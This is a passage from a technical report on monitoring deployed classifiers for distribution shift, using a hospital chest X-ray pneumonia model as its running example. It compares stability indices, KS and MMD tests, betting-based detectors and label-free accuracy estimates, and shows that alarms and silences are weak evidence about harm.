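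The next table applies the formula to ten bins and 5,000 reference images.

| Images in window | Average index with no shift | Threshold for a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 1,400 | 0.008 | 0.015 |

The first row is only a rough guide. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 records in each sample and at least five expected records in every bin. A window of 50 with ten equal bins falls far short of the first condition and only just meets the second. The index is also undefined if a bin is empty, because calculating it would require the logarithm of zero. Software often replaces the zero with a small number, and the index depends on which number it uses. If a bin that should hold 10% of the data is empty and the software enters 0.01%, that bin alone adds 0.69 to the index.

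In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues with ten bins and no shift, the index reached a fixed threshold of 0.25 in 23.6% of samples of 50, 0.9% of samples of 100 and practically none of 200. When they simulated a moderate shift with a true index of 0.1, it reached 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 but only 4% of samples of 200. A hospital using this threshold would thus get fewer alarms about the same real shift if it collected more data. This is defensible if the hospital wants to ignore every shift with a true index below 0.25, but then most of the alarms at 50 images are due to sampling noise.

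A threshold that depends on sample size has the opposite weakness: with enough records, it will flag a trivial change. Potgieter and colleagues propose a test that avoids both problems. The user sets the largest tolerable change in any bin, such as two percentage points, and the test raises an alarm only when the data would be unlikely under changes within that limit. The limit applies to the inputs, not to the model's accuracy.

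### Thirty simulated days

*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* measured how false alarms add up over 30 simulated days. The study used about 30,000 records with 14 features from the Adult Income dataset. It drew each day's batch at random from the reference data, so every alarm was false, and it repeated each setting five times. It tested the stability index with ten bins and a threshold of 0.2, KS tests, MMD, a related distance called LSDD, and a domain classifier that fired when its AUC reached 0.6.

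The table shows the average number of days with a false alarm, out of 30.

| Detector | Batch of 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability index | 30 | 29 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| KS tests | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Domain classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The formula explains the result for the index at 50 records. Each feature has about a 35% chance of exceeding 0.2, so with 14 independent features an alarm is almost certain every day. At 100 records, the same calculation predicts about 7 alarm days, but the study found 29. At 150 records, it predicts almost none, but the study found 12.2. Sparse or empty bins might account for the difference, since several features are categorical and some categories may be rare. The general pattern is credible, but a batch size of 200 is not a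 safe minimum for other data.

The KS results are harder to explain. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level should produce about 15 alarm days, but the study reports 0.4 or fewer. Its "standard" KS results may already include the Bonferroni correction, because the study lists Seldon's Alibi Detect package among its tools, and the documentation for that package's KS detector, *alibi_detect.cd.ks*, gives the correction as the default. Even with the correction, we would expect up to 1.5 alarm days, so something else probably made the tests conservative, such as features with few distinct values.

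The study's abstract reports fewer false alarms after Bonferroni correction, but its detailed tables give identical counts with and without the correction for KS, MMD and LSDD at every batch size. The study also gives the corrected level for 14 features as 0.007, but 0.05/14 is 0.0036. MMD and LSDD each test all the features together, so they have no separate feature tests to correct. The correction reduces false alarms in theory, but this experiment doesn't show by how much.

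A detector can have few false alarms because it hardly reacts to anything. The study gradually raised the ages in the data by up to 20 years over ten days, with batches of 200. KS tests fired on 90% of those days, the index on 84%, and MMD on none. MMD's near-perfect false alarm record is therefore no reason to choose it, at least with the default kernel.

The title refers to alarm fatigue, in which staff begin to ignore or switch off alarms after too many false ones. The study includes this as a danger, but no staff were observed, so its results don't show how many false alarms are too many. A hospital can start by estimating how much staff time false alarms would take. If an imaging specialist needs half a day to investigate each alarm, 18 false alarms a year would take nine working days, while 15 a month would take more than a third of that person's time. This estimate does not show whether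 the remaining alarms signal any harm.

### Average run length

For continuous monitoring, specifying how long the detector should run before its first false alarm is more useful than specifying a false alarm rate per test. The *average run length* is the mean number of steps until that alarm when no shift has occurred. For independent daily tests with false alarm rate $\alpha$, the average run length is $1/\alpha$ days, so a 5% rate gives 20 days.

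The time to a false alarm varies widely around the average. A detector with an average run length of 365 days still has about an 8% chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days and a 63% chance of at least one within the year.

The formula $1/\alpha$ for the expected number of tests until a false alarm fails when consecutive tests share data. A detector that retests the latest 200 images after each new image nearly repeats its previous test, so its false alarms cluster. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (2021) describes the usual convention, which is to set an upper bound on the false alarm rate at each step. A user who knows only that bound may not know how long the detector will normally run before a false alarm.

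Some software lets users set the run length directly. According to Seldon, which develops Alibi Detect, the package's online detectors take an expected run time instead of a p-value. They simulate many streams from the reference data and choose thresholds that give the requested run time on average. A longer expected run time means slower detection. The *alibi_detect.cd.fet_online* module carries a warning that, with several features, the detector meets the target run time accurately only if the feature streams are independent.

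Ackerman and colleagues applied another sequential method, change-point detection, to a classifier's confidence in its chosen class. After each new record, the method finds the split of the sequence at which the earlier and later values differ most. It raises an alarm if that difference exceeds a threshold designed to keep the false alarm rate at $\alpha$ for each step, given that no alarm has come before. The user does not have to choose a window size, and the split estimates when the shift began.

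### Testing by betting

Some newer methods treat monitoring as a betting game. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) develops a version for text and images. An algorithm bets on how new data will differ from normal data, and it gains imaginary money when they differ in the way it predicted.

1. Before observation $X_t$ arrives, the algorithm uses past observations to choose a score $f_t$ that should be higher after a shift.
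2. It calculates the score of $X_t$ and subtracts the average score on a calibration set of $m$ normal examples $Z_1,\dots,Z_m$. This gives the return: $r_t = f_t(X_t) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_i f_t(Z_i)$.
3. It updates its wealth, starting from $M_0 = 0$, with a bet size $\lambda$ small enough that it can never lose everything: $M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda r_t)$.
4. It raises an alarm when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$.

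The 1 added to $M_{t-1}$ is a new unit of money at every step, in case the shift begins there. If nothing has changed and the calibration average is exact, the return averages zero. Wealth then grows on average only by the added units, so it averages $t$ after $t$ observations. When the alarm goes off, average wealth is likewise no greater than the average number of observations so far. The alarm requires wealth of at least $1/\alpha$, so the average run length must also be at least $1/\alpha$. This holds for any score that the algorithm chooses before seeing the new observation, so the detector can adapt the score as data accumulate and still control false alarms.

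Suppose the X-ray hospital wants an average run length of one year, or 73,000 images. It uses a fixed score of 1 for a portable image and 0 for any other, a calibration average of 0.05 and a bet size of 0.5. A portable image multiplies the wealth by 1.475, and any other image multiplies it by 0.975. With 5% portable images, these factors average exactly 1. With 30%, wealth typically grows by about 10% per image and reaches the alarm threshold of 73,000 after roughly 100 images, or half a day, whereas the daily test would run only after all 200.

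The weak point is the calibration average. Zhou and colleagues prove their guarantee only in the limit of an infinitely large calibration set, although 30 examples gave effective control in their experiments. In the X-ray example, 30 would be far too few, because about one in five sets of 30 normal images would include no portable ones. The calibration average would then be zero, the wealth could never fall, and the detector would give a false alarm within three days. Results averaged over many calibration sets can hide such failures, and a hospital has only one set. This error may affect an algorithm that keeps changing its score less than one that uses a fixed score, but a hospital with thousands of normal images has no reason to use only 30.

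Zhou and colleagues tested their method on restaurant reviews, bird photographs and clinical notes. The notes came from an AI scribe, a program that drafts records of patient visits, in the rheumatology department of the University of California, San Francisco. The data included the drafts and the clinicians' edits from the 60 days before and the 60 days after a known update to the scribe's model. At the same target run length, detectors that learned their scores found the change substantially faster than those with scores fixed in advance.

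One version scored the notes using yes-or-no questions proposed by a large language model. It was slower on the scribe data than a version using a network's internal features, but its questions helped explain the change. After the update, clinicians restructured the drafts and removed unnecessary content less often. Many rheumatologists also reported better structure and less unnecessary information, so the change the alarm detected appears to have been an improvement. When labels are available, the same procedure can monitor a model's errors instead of its inputs.

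This is encouraging evidence from a real clinical system, but it covers only one department and one update, and the researchers knew the date of the update. They also built their test streams by drawing notes from the periods before and after it. The experiment therefore does not show how often the detector would raise an alarm over an ordinary year with holidays, new staff and changing seasons.

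### Correlated and seasonal data

The guarantee for the betting method assumes independent observations from a single distribution until the shift. Most of the tests described so far require a similar assumption, which hospital data often violate.

Suppose every patient in a window of 200 X-rays has two nearly identical images. The window then contains only about 100 independent observations, but the KS test calculates its threshold as if there were 200. With 5,000 independent reference images, its false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 30%. A hospital can prevent this by keeping one image per patient, or by using a permutation test that keeps each patient's images together when shuffling.

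Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, try to make testing more efficient by dividing the data into batches and comparing the distances between them. Their method still requires the data in different batches to be independent. If one unusual week supplies several batches, those batches may all differ from the reference for the same reason.

Seasonal alarms, by contrast, reflect a real change in the distribution. Collecting more images only makes the difference more statistically significant, and a betting detector will keep gaining wealth until it fires. The hospital has to change the comparison, either by testing Sundays against earlier Sundays and January against earlier Januaries, or by testing winter and summer patients separately. A comparison with last January will also include any other changes since then, such as a new scanner,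 so it cannot entirely replace a fixed reference.

### Calibrating on past normal periods

A hospital can also set the threshold by simulation. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes how to do this for measures such as the stability index. The hospital holds the reference shares fixed, draws a random sample from them of the same size as the window, and calculates the measure. It repeats this many times to get the measure's distribution when no shift has occurred, then takes the threshold from the upper end.

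This works for small windows where the chi-squared approximation is poor. But it accounts only for variation from drawing independent records. Real days vary more, because a bus accident or a busy clinic can change many records at once. As described earlier, thresholds set on shuffled data failed badly on two real data streams for related reasons.

Old data in their original order are a better basis for setting a deployed detector's alarm threshold. The hospital first chooses a period in which later diagnoses confirmed the classifier's performance and the records show no change of scanner, software or patient intake. It then runs the detector on every day of that period, using separate reference data. If the detector tests 14 features, the hospital records only the smallest p-value each day. A threshold set from these daily values already accounts for correlation between the features, so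 no Bonferroni correction is necessary.

With a year of such days, a hospital that accepts four false alarms a year sets the threshold between the fourth and fifth smallest of the 365 values. Four events give only a rough estimate of the true rate. Even if the days were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about one false alarm a year to ten. Setting a threshold for one false alarm every five years would require far more history than most hospitals have, or an assumption about how the rarest values are distributed.

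The choice of period used to set the threshold matters as much as its length. If the period includes an unnoticed shift, the threshold will be too lax, and the detector may later miss a change of the same size. Removing every unusual day makes the threshold too strict, so ordinary bad weeks will set off alarms. Tan and colleagues describe a company that keeps its past windows and records whether each had shifted, based on earlier checks against labels. A hospital with a similar archive can use the unchanged windows to set the threshold and the shifted ones to measure power.

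It should also hold back the last few months of the archive and count the alarms in them before the detector goes live. If a threshold set for four false alarms a year produces ten alarms in three months, either the calibration period was unusually calm or the data have already shifted.

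## What an alarm or a silence says about harm

A carefully set threshold limits how often a detector fires when nothing has changed. It doesn't prevent alarms about real but harmless changes, such as the tilted sixes and rotated objects in the 2019 experiments. The researchers had to check labelled examples to learn that those changes were harmless. Badea and colleagues built changes to chest X-ray data that algebra shows to be harmless, then looked at which tests fired.

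### A change that never reaches the outputs

The study used two public classifiers with the same network design, DenseNet-121. One was trained on the CheXpert collection of X-rays and the other on MIMIC-CXR. The researchers ran both on X-rays from the NIH and focused on five findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs.

Each network converts an image into 1,024 internal features, which form a vector $h$. A final layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$ turns them into one score for each of 18 outputs:

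$$z = Wh + b$$

These scores, called logits, become probabilities in a last step. Because 1,024 features feed only 18 scores, many different feature vectors produce the same scores. If the features move by an amount $\delta$ for which $W\delta = 0$, then

$$W(h+\delta) + b = Wh + b$$

and every probability and decision stays the same. Imagine a layer with two features and a single score equal to their sum. Adding 3 to one feature and subtracting 3 from the other changes both features but not the score.

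To find such a movement, the researchers took the direction $v$ in which the features of the reference images varied most and removed the part that affects the scores:

$$v_{\text{null}} = v - W^{\top}(WW^{\top})^{+}Wv$$

The $+$ marks a pseudoinverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse when a matrix has none. They moved the features of 2,000 images along this direction by three amounts in each of two classifiers. No output changed by more than about $4 \times 10^{-14}$, which is rounding error.

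They then ran two MMD tests on samples of 200 altered and 200 unaltered images. The test on internal features, compressed to 64 numbers with principal components analysis, detected a shift in all six cases, but the test on the scores for the five findings detected none. The changes were fairly large but not extreme, ranking between the 60th and 97th percentiles of the study's ordinary image alterations on the feature test's scale.

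As with the rotated objects, the feature alarms were correct but gave no reason to withdraw the classifier. This kind of change is harmless only for the outputs in use. It might matter if the hospital later replaced the final layer or fed the internal features to another program.

The feature test also misses changes that are lost when the features are reduced to 64 numbers, a limitation of any test that compresses its data. When the researchers moved the features in a direction that the reduction discards, the test fired in none of six cases.

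### Thirty altered conditions

Badea and colleagues also altered the images themselves in ten ways, including brightness, blur, noise, rotation and a covered centre, each at three strengths. With two classifiers, this gave 60 comparisons with unaltered reference images. The feature test fired in 97% of them and the score test in 52%. At the lowest strength, the rates were 90% and 45%. On unaltered images, each test fired in one or two of 30 windows per classifier, so false alarms explain little of the difference between the tests.

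These alterations affected the outputs somewhat. For a typical condition, about 13% of the squared change in the features lay in directions that can alter the five scores, compared with 0.5% for a change in a random direction. The other 87% had no effect on those scores, but a feature test may well respond to it.

A high alarm rate would be more useful if larger distances meant more harm. To check this, the researchers tried to predict the harm, measured as loss of performance, from each of nine signals, such as the distance between the average probabilities before and after the alteration. They fitted the relation between signal and harm on nine kinds of alteration in one classifier, then predicted the harm from the tenth kind in the other classifier. They compared these predictions with a baseline that always predicted the average harm.

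Their main measure of harm was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. A predicted probability of 0.9 gives a squared gap of 0.01 if the patient has the disease and 0.81 if not. They also measured calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and F1, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. The table gives each signal's prediction error divided by the baseline's, so a value below 1 means the signal improved on the baseline.

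| Signal | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between average probabilities | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| MMD on probabilities | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| MMD on internal features | 1.11 | 1.03 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Distance between average pixel values | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

No signal was best for every kind of harm. The distance between average probabilities predicted Brier harm well, but for AUC and F1 it did worse than using no signal. MMD on internal features showed the reverse pattern. MMD on probabilities beat the baseline in all four columns but was not the best in any. The researchers had planned significance tests only for the Brier score, so the other columns are only suggestive. In those tests, three signals based on outputs beat the baseline, and neither signal based on internal features did.

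The measures can disagree because they respond to different errors. In another set of cases, the researchers raised every image's score for a finding by the same amount. This kept the images in the same order, so the AUC did not change, but the probabilities became slightly less accurate. The shift was therefore benign by AUC but, with a strict enough tolerance, harmful by a measure of probability accuracy. Some of the image alterations reduced calibration error, which fell in 22 of the 60 comparisons.

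The study has serious limits as evidence about hospitals. All its shifts were artificial, with no change in patients, disease prevalence or workflow. The two classifiers were also weak, with average AUCs of 0.733 and 0.714, below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set. They kept both and disclosed the departure from their plan. After the main analysis, they also added the control that protects all 18 outputs, although the invariance it relies on follows from algebra.

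An exploratory repeat with two newer networks, whose AUCs were 0.765 and 0.772, gave similar alarm rates. The feature test fired in 57 of 60 comparisons and the score test in 36. In six new cases that left the five scores unchanged, the feature test again fired every time and the score test never did. Unlike in the first experiment, signals from internal features predicted Brier harm better than the baseline. The difference between change and harm was therefore more consistent across the two experiments than the ranking of signals, though both used the same X-rays.

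### The same shift with a different classifier

Harm also depends on which classifier receives the shifted data. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) illustrates this with two classifiers that learned from different views of the same data. The same shift leaves one unaffected and makes the other fail completely, but a detector that compares only the inputs gives the same result for both.

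Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2024), in *McUDI*, measured the consequences outside medicine. Their models predicted failures of computing jobs in Google's data and of hard disks in data from Backblaze, a storage company. They checked whether KS tests fired on the batches where a model's error rate had changed significantly. The tests fired on 72% of such batches for disks and 90% for jobs. But they also fired on 91% and 100% of the batches where the error rate was stable. (The study calls the detected share "specificity", which usually means the share of harmless cases without an alarm.)

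The alarms probably carried almost no information about errors. Taken literally, these figures would make an alarm weak evidence that the model was fine, but each data set had only a few dozen batches, so the difference may be due to chance. Testing only the features the model relied on most raised the share of stable batches without an alarm from 9% to 44% for the disks, but only from 0% to 1% for the jobs.

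### Identical images and different outcomes

False alarms waste time, but missing a harmful shift is more dangerous. A detector without labels cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the input distribution unchanged.

Suppose two hospitals use the pneumonia classifier, and one day each hospital's 200 X-rays happen to be identical to the other's. In both hospitals, the classifier marks 20 images and clears 180. In the first hospital, 10 of the marked patients and 10 of the cleared patients have pneumonia, so the classifier makes 20 errors. Its accuracy is 90% and its sensitivity is 50%. In the second, heart failure causes most of the shadows, and many patients arrive with infections too recent to show on an X-ray. Pneumonia is present in 4 of the marked patients and 24 of the cleared patients, so the classifier makes 40 errors. Its accuracy is 80% and its sensitivity is 14%.

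A label-free tool calculates a quantity $T$ from the images, the classifier's outputs and the reference data. The outputs depend only on the images, so if both hospitals use the same reference data, $T$ is the same in both, and the tool raises an alarm in both or in neither.

Real windows never match exactly, but the argument carries over to probabilities. If $p(y\mid x)$ changes while $p(x)$ stays the same, $T$ has the same distribution as before the change, so

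$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{concept shift, same } p(x)) = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{no shift})$$

If a concept shift leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, a label-free detector with a 5% false alarm rate has only a 5% chance of detecting it. Larger windows, better networks or combinations of label-free tools cannot raise a detector's power above its false alarm rate in this case. Many concept shifts also change the inputs, however, and a detector can fire on those changes.

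Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, used 1.37 million Lending Club loans to demonstrate that label-free measures cannot detect a change in outcomes when the features stay the same. Solozobov built a model from the 2008 loans to predict defaults and monitored the next ten years with four such measures, then reversed the recorded outcomes of 3% to 25% of each year's loans without changing the features. None of the measures changed in any year, and they could not have, because none of them used the outcomes. As Solozobov acknowledges, the result checks that the software works as intended.

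The same loans show how an alarm can become uninformative. Even without reversed outcomes, all four measures exceeded their thresholds every year from 2012 to 2018, because the borrowers and lending standards had changed since 2008. The combined alarm was already at its maximum, so further damage could not raise it.

Solozobov suggests comparing several models, because new disagreements between them might reveal a changed relation even when the inputs appear unchanged. This could work if the inputs have changed in a way the detector missed. If they really are unchanged, each model's pattern of predictions stays the same, and the models disagree no more than before.

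The same limit affects how researchers test detectors. Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024), in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, point out that many artificial data streams create concept shift by changing only the labels, which makes them unsuitable for testing detectors that use only inputs. They therefore tested seven detectors on 11 real streams, but could count missed changes and false alarms on only one, because the others had no known change points.

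That stream contained five abrupt changes. The detector with the best overall score, a domain classifier called D3, missed three of them. It scored well because it rarely gave false alarms and reacted quickly to the changes it did detect. Two other detectors detected all five changes but gave false alarms about four and nine times as often as D3. These results use the settings that worked best for each detector on that stream, and a hospital would not know those settings in advance.

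Whether a detector stays silent also depends on what it measures. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs a massive shift that leaves the distribution of the monitored score unchanged.

### How many alarms signal harm

The value of an alarm depends on how common harmful and benign shifts are. This example uses assumed rates, not estimates from any hospital. A harmful shift occurs in 2% of weeks, a benign shift in 30% and no shift in 68%. The detector catches 80% of each kind of shift and has a false alarm rate of 5%. Over 1,000 weeks, these rates give the following averages.

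| Type of week | Weeks | With alarm | Without alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful shift | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Benign shift | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| No shift | 680 | 34 | 646 |
| Total | 1,000 | 290 | 710 |

The probability of harm after an alarm is

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.8}{0.02 \times 0.8 + 0.30 \times 0.8 + 0.68 \times 0.05} \approx 0.055$$

So only 5.5% of alarms involve harm, even though the detector catches 80% of harmful shifts. The hospital would have about 15 alarm weeks a year, of which fewer than one on average would involve harm. Some of these alarms would share a cause, such as a new scanner that stays in use for years, so the hospital could need fewer separate investigations.

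If the weeks with benign shifts had no shift instead, the detector would raise 49 false alarms in 1,000 weeks, and 16 of its 65 alarms, or 25%, would signal harm. Benign shifts are therefore the main problem here. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% raises the share of alarms that signal harm only from 5.5% to 6.1%. A detector that fired in 20% of benign weeks instead of 80%, with the same power against harmful shifts, would raise it to 14.5%. Methods for predicting harm are designed to be selective in this way, but they need further assumptions.

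The probability of harm still nearly triples after an alarm, from 2% to 5.5%. This may justify checking some labels, but it is weak evidence for switching off the classifier.

Silence is reassuring only if harmful shifts usually change the inputs. If all of them do, 4 of the 710 silent weeks are harmful, or 0.6%. If half of them leave the inputs unchanged, the detector still fires in 8 of the 10 weeks with a visible harmful shift, but in only 0.5 of the other 10 on average, because it detects those shifts only at its false alarm rate. That leaves 11.5 harmful weeks among 717.5 silent ones, so the probability of harm in a silent week is 1.6%, compared with 2% before the test. The probability of harm after an alarm also falls, from 5.5% to 3%.

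Once the labels arrive, a hospital can replace some of these assumptions with counts from its own records. But if only one week a year is harmful, most hospitals would need many years of records to estimate that rate with any precision. Studies of natural shift in hospitals can also help estimate the rates of harmful and benign shifts.

### Reading input and output alarms together

An input alarm comes from a test on the images or the network's internal features, and an output alarm comes from a test on the network's scores or probabilities. An output alarm can occur without an input alarm, even though the outputs depend on the inputs. Badea and colleagues saw this in the two newer networks when they raised the scores by fixed amounts. The output test fired in all four cases with the larger increases, while the feature test fired in none of the six cases. The features had moved only slightly,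 but in directions that strongly affect the scores. With the original classifiers, the feature test fired in five of six such cases and the output test in three, so neither test is always more sensitive.

The hospital should also check that the outputs it monitors can vary. In the two original classifiers, seven of the 18 outputs, including those for emphysema and hernia, were effectively constant because their weights were nearly zero, so using them in an output test adds no information.

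When there is an input alarm but no output alarm, Badea and colleagues recommend investigating scanner settings, image processing, the mix of devices and the source of the data. They advise against claiming that clinical performance has declined, or returning to an older model, on that evidence alone. The table shows how to interpret each combination of input and output results, assuming no false alarms.

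| Input test | Output test | What the hospital can say | What it still does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | The images and the classifier's outputs have both changed. | Whether performance is worse. Marking 32 images a day instead of 20 may be right if more patients have pneumonia. |
| Alarm | Silence | The images have changed, with no detected effect on the outputs. | Whether the outputs still match the diagnoses, and whether the output test had enough power to detect a change. |
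| Silence | Alarm | The outputs have changed. | Whether the input test missed a change in the images, or someone altered the classifier or its software. |
| Silence | Silence | Neither test found a change, so a shift that either test reliably detects is unlikely. | Whether a smaller shift has occurred, or a concept shift that leaves the images unchanged. |

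## Estimating lost accuracy without labels

When the images and the classifier's outputs have both changed, a hospital still needs to know whether the classifier is making more errors. Several tools try to estimate this before the diagnoses arrive by using a signal, such as low confidence, that was associated with errors on labelled reference data. They assume that this association still holds after the shift.

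Any tool that estimates accuracy without labels must assume something about the classifier or the shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no single method can estimate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy under every type of shift.

The shadow from the first section shows why. It appears on the X-rays of 60% of patients with pneumonia and 6% of the others. Suppose a simple classifier labels every image with the shadow as pneumonia, and the share of images with the shadow rises from 11% to 22%. The cause could be label shift, where more patients have pneumonia but the shadow is as common as before within each group, or covariate shift, where more patients have the shadow but their risk of pneumonia is the same as before.

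| | Before | After label shift | After covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with the shadow | 11% | 22% | 22% |
| Patients with pneumonia | 10% | 30% | 15% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 84% | 86% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% | 77% |

If the hospital requires at least 85% accuracy, the shift is harmful only under the first explanation. The unlabelled images are the same under both explanations, so the hospital can't tell from them whether the shift is harmful.

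### Counting images with low confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the classifier's average confidence, the mean probability it gives its predicted class. If that mean is 0.93, the estimate is 93%. Modern networks are often overconfident, so this estimate tends to be too high.

Garg and colleagues proposed a correction called average thresholded confidence. The user gives each labelled validation image a score, such as the probability of the chosen class, and picks a threshold so that the share of images scoring below it equals the classifier's error rate. The share of new images scoring below that threshold is the estimated error rate on the new data.

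Suppose the classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 validation images, and 100 of the 1,000 score below 0.70. The threshold is then 0.70. If 150 of 1,000 new images score below it, the estimated error rate is 15% and the estimated accuracy is 85%.

The images below the threshold need not be the ones that the classifier got wrong. Some of them are right, and some errors lie above the threshold. The method works because these two groups have the same size on the validation data:

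$$\text{estimated error} - \text{true error} = P(\text{below, right}) - P(\text{above, wrong})$$

After a shift, the estimate is correct only if the two groups still balance. The next table gives counts per 1,000 images for one case where they balance and one where they don't.

| | Validation images | New images, balance kept | New images, confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below threshold, wrong | 60 | 90 | 90 |
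| Below threshold, right | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Above threshold, wrong | 40 | 60 | 160 |
| Estimated accuracy | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 85% | 75% |

The last column could describe the portable-scanner shortcut from the first section if the network is confident when it marks healthier patients as ill. Those errors would then be above the threshold, so the estimate would miss them.

Even when the balance holds, one day's images give only a rough estimate. If 30 of 200 images fall below the threshold, the estimated error rate is 15%, with a 95% margin of about five percentage points either way.

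Garg and colleagues tested the method on photographs, satellite images, cell images and text. For natural shifts between versions of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the method's estimates were wrong by 0.8 percentage points on average. Estimates based on average confidence were wrong by 6.0 points, even after the researchers corrected the models' overconfidence on the original data.

The estimates were less accurate when the new data contained subgroups that were missing from training. In four such tests, the average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points, compared with 4.2 to 10.3 points for shifts within familiar subgroups. A hospital whose classifier was trained on adults should therefore be wary of such an estimate when it begins to admit children. The method can also overestimate accuracy, which is the more dangerous error. It did so in a simplified model with one genuine and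 one misleading feature when the genuine feature's range shrank.

### Estimating sensitivity

Estimated accuracy can be high even when the classifier misses most cases of a rare disease. To estimate sensitivity, a tool also needs the expected numbers of true and false positives and negatives, which it can get by adding up the predicted probabilities.

On a day with 200 X-rays, the classifier might mark 20 and clear 180. If the marked images have an average pneumonia probability of 50%, about 10 of them should show pneumonia. If the cleared images average 5.6%, the classifier has probably missed another 10 cases. The estimated accuracy is 90% and the estimated sensitivity is 50%.

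Now suppose the network is overconfident about the cleared images and assigns them an average probability of 2.8%. The expected number of missed cases falls from 10 to 5. Estimated accuracy rises by only 2.5 points, to 92.5%, but estimated sensitivity rises to 67%. The sensitivity estimate depends heavily on small probabilities assigned to many images, and a network may estimate those badly.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, measured how large such errors become. They trained a network to classify skin lesions into seven types and tested it on seven collections from other institutions. They also used two sets of small photographs with 190 artificial changes. In the training data for both photograph sets, some classes were much rarer than others.

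Networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Li and colleagues therefore corrected the confidence separately for each predicted class. The table shows the average estimation error, in percentage points, for four confidence methods, with one correction for all classes and with a separate correction for each.

| Measure | One correction | Separate corrections |
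|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| AUC | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| F1 | 21.3 | 14.0 |
| Sensitivity | 20.4 | 15.0 |
| Precision | 31.2 | 27.0 |

Separate corrections helped with every measure, but an average error of 15 points is too large for most decisions about a diagnostic tool. With an error that size, a tool with an estimated sensitivity of 80% could easily have a true sensitivity of 65%. The best single method for estimating accuracy, average thresholded confidence with a prior adjustment of the probabilities, had an average error of 2.9 points, but a hospital should not assume that it estimates sensitivity equally well.

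A change in how common the classes are can make the accuracy estimate unreliable. When one of the photograph tests contained only the two rarest classes, the estimate's average error was 27.0 points with a single correction and 21.7 points with separate corrections.

If a hospital knows what is about to change, it can try to simulate the change. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) describes a method that alters images to represent, for example, a different scanner. On chest X-rays, performance changes on the altered images correlated at 0.93 with the changes on real shifted data. The best conventional test, which altered image sharpness, reached 0.30.

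Predicted losses can correlate highly with the true losses and still be the wrong size. For example, predictions that are always half the true loss would correlate perfectly. The agreement in ranking was weaker, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Demographic shifts were harder to predict than scanner shifts. The method cannot warn about a change that nobody thought to imitate.

### Training a second model to find errors

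A low probability is only one possible sign of error. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the first model's errors from the first model's inputs. Predicting errors can be easier than the original task. If the pneumonia classifier does badly on portable images, the second model only needs to recognise portable images, not diagnose pneumonia.

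The second model may predict errors poorly, so Amoukou and colleagues use its predictions only in a *selector* that separates high-error inputs from the rest. They calibrate the selector on labelled data that neither model was trained on. They try many pairs of thresholds, one above which a true error counts as high and one above which a predicted error leads the selector to flag the input. Among the pairs for which less than 20% of flagged inputs have low error, they choose the one that flags the largest share of high-error inputs.

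Suppose the classifier gets 100 of 1,000 labelled X-rays wrong. The selector flags 80 images, 65 that the classifier got wrong and 15 that it got right. It catches 65% of the errors, and 19% of its flags are mistaken. Mistaken flags make up 1.5% of all images.

If the selector later flags 13% of new images, and mistaken flags still make up no more than 1.5% of the total, the model must be wrong on at least 11.5% of the new images. The first version of the test compares this lower bound with the original error rate of 10%, and the second compares it with 6.5%, the share of original images that the model got wrong and the selector flagged. Both versions add margins for sampling error and can run after every new image.

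The second version reacts sooner, because the selector flagged 8% of images before the shift and any clear rise above that level triggers an alarm. But it tracks only the errors that the selector can find. If those become more common while other errors become less common, it may raise an alarm even though the total number of errors has not changed.

The false-alarm guarantee limits the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs, whether there is a benign shift or no shift at all. It assumes that the share of inputs that are flagged but have low error, averaged since monitoring began, does not rise above its original level.

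New portable scanners could violate this condition. If the selector has learned to flag portable images and the new scanners produce much better ones, it will flag many images that the classifier gets right. The monitor may then raise a false alarm that the guarantee does not cover. The guarantee does not cover missed harm either. If a new kind of error appears on images that the selector does not flag, the monitor will not raise an alarm.

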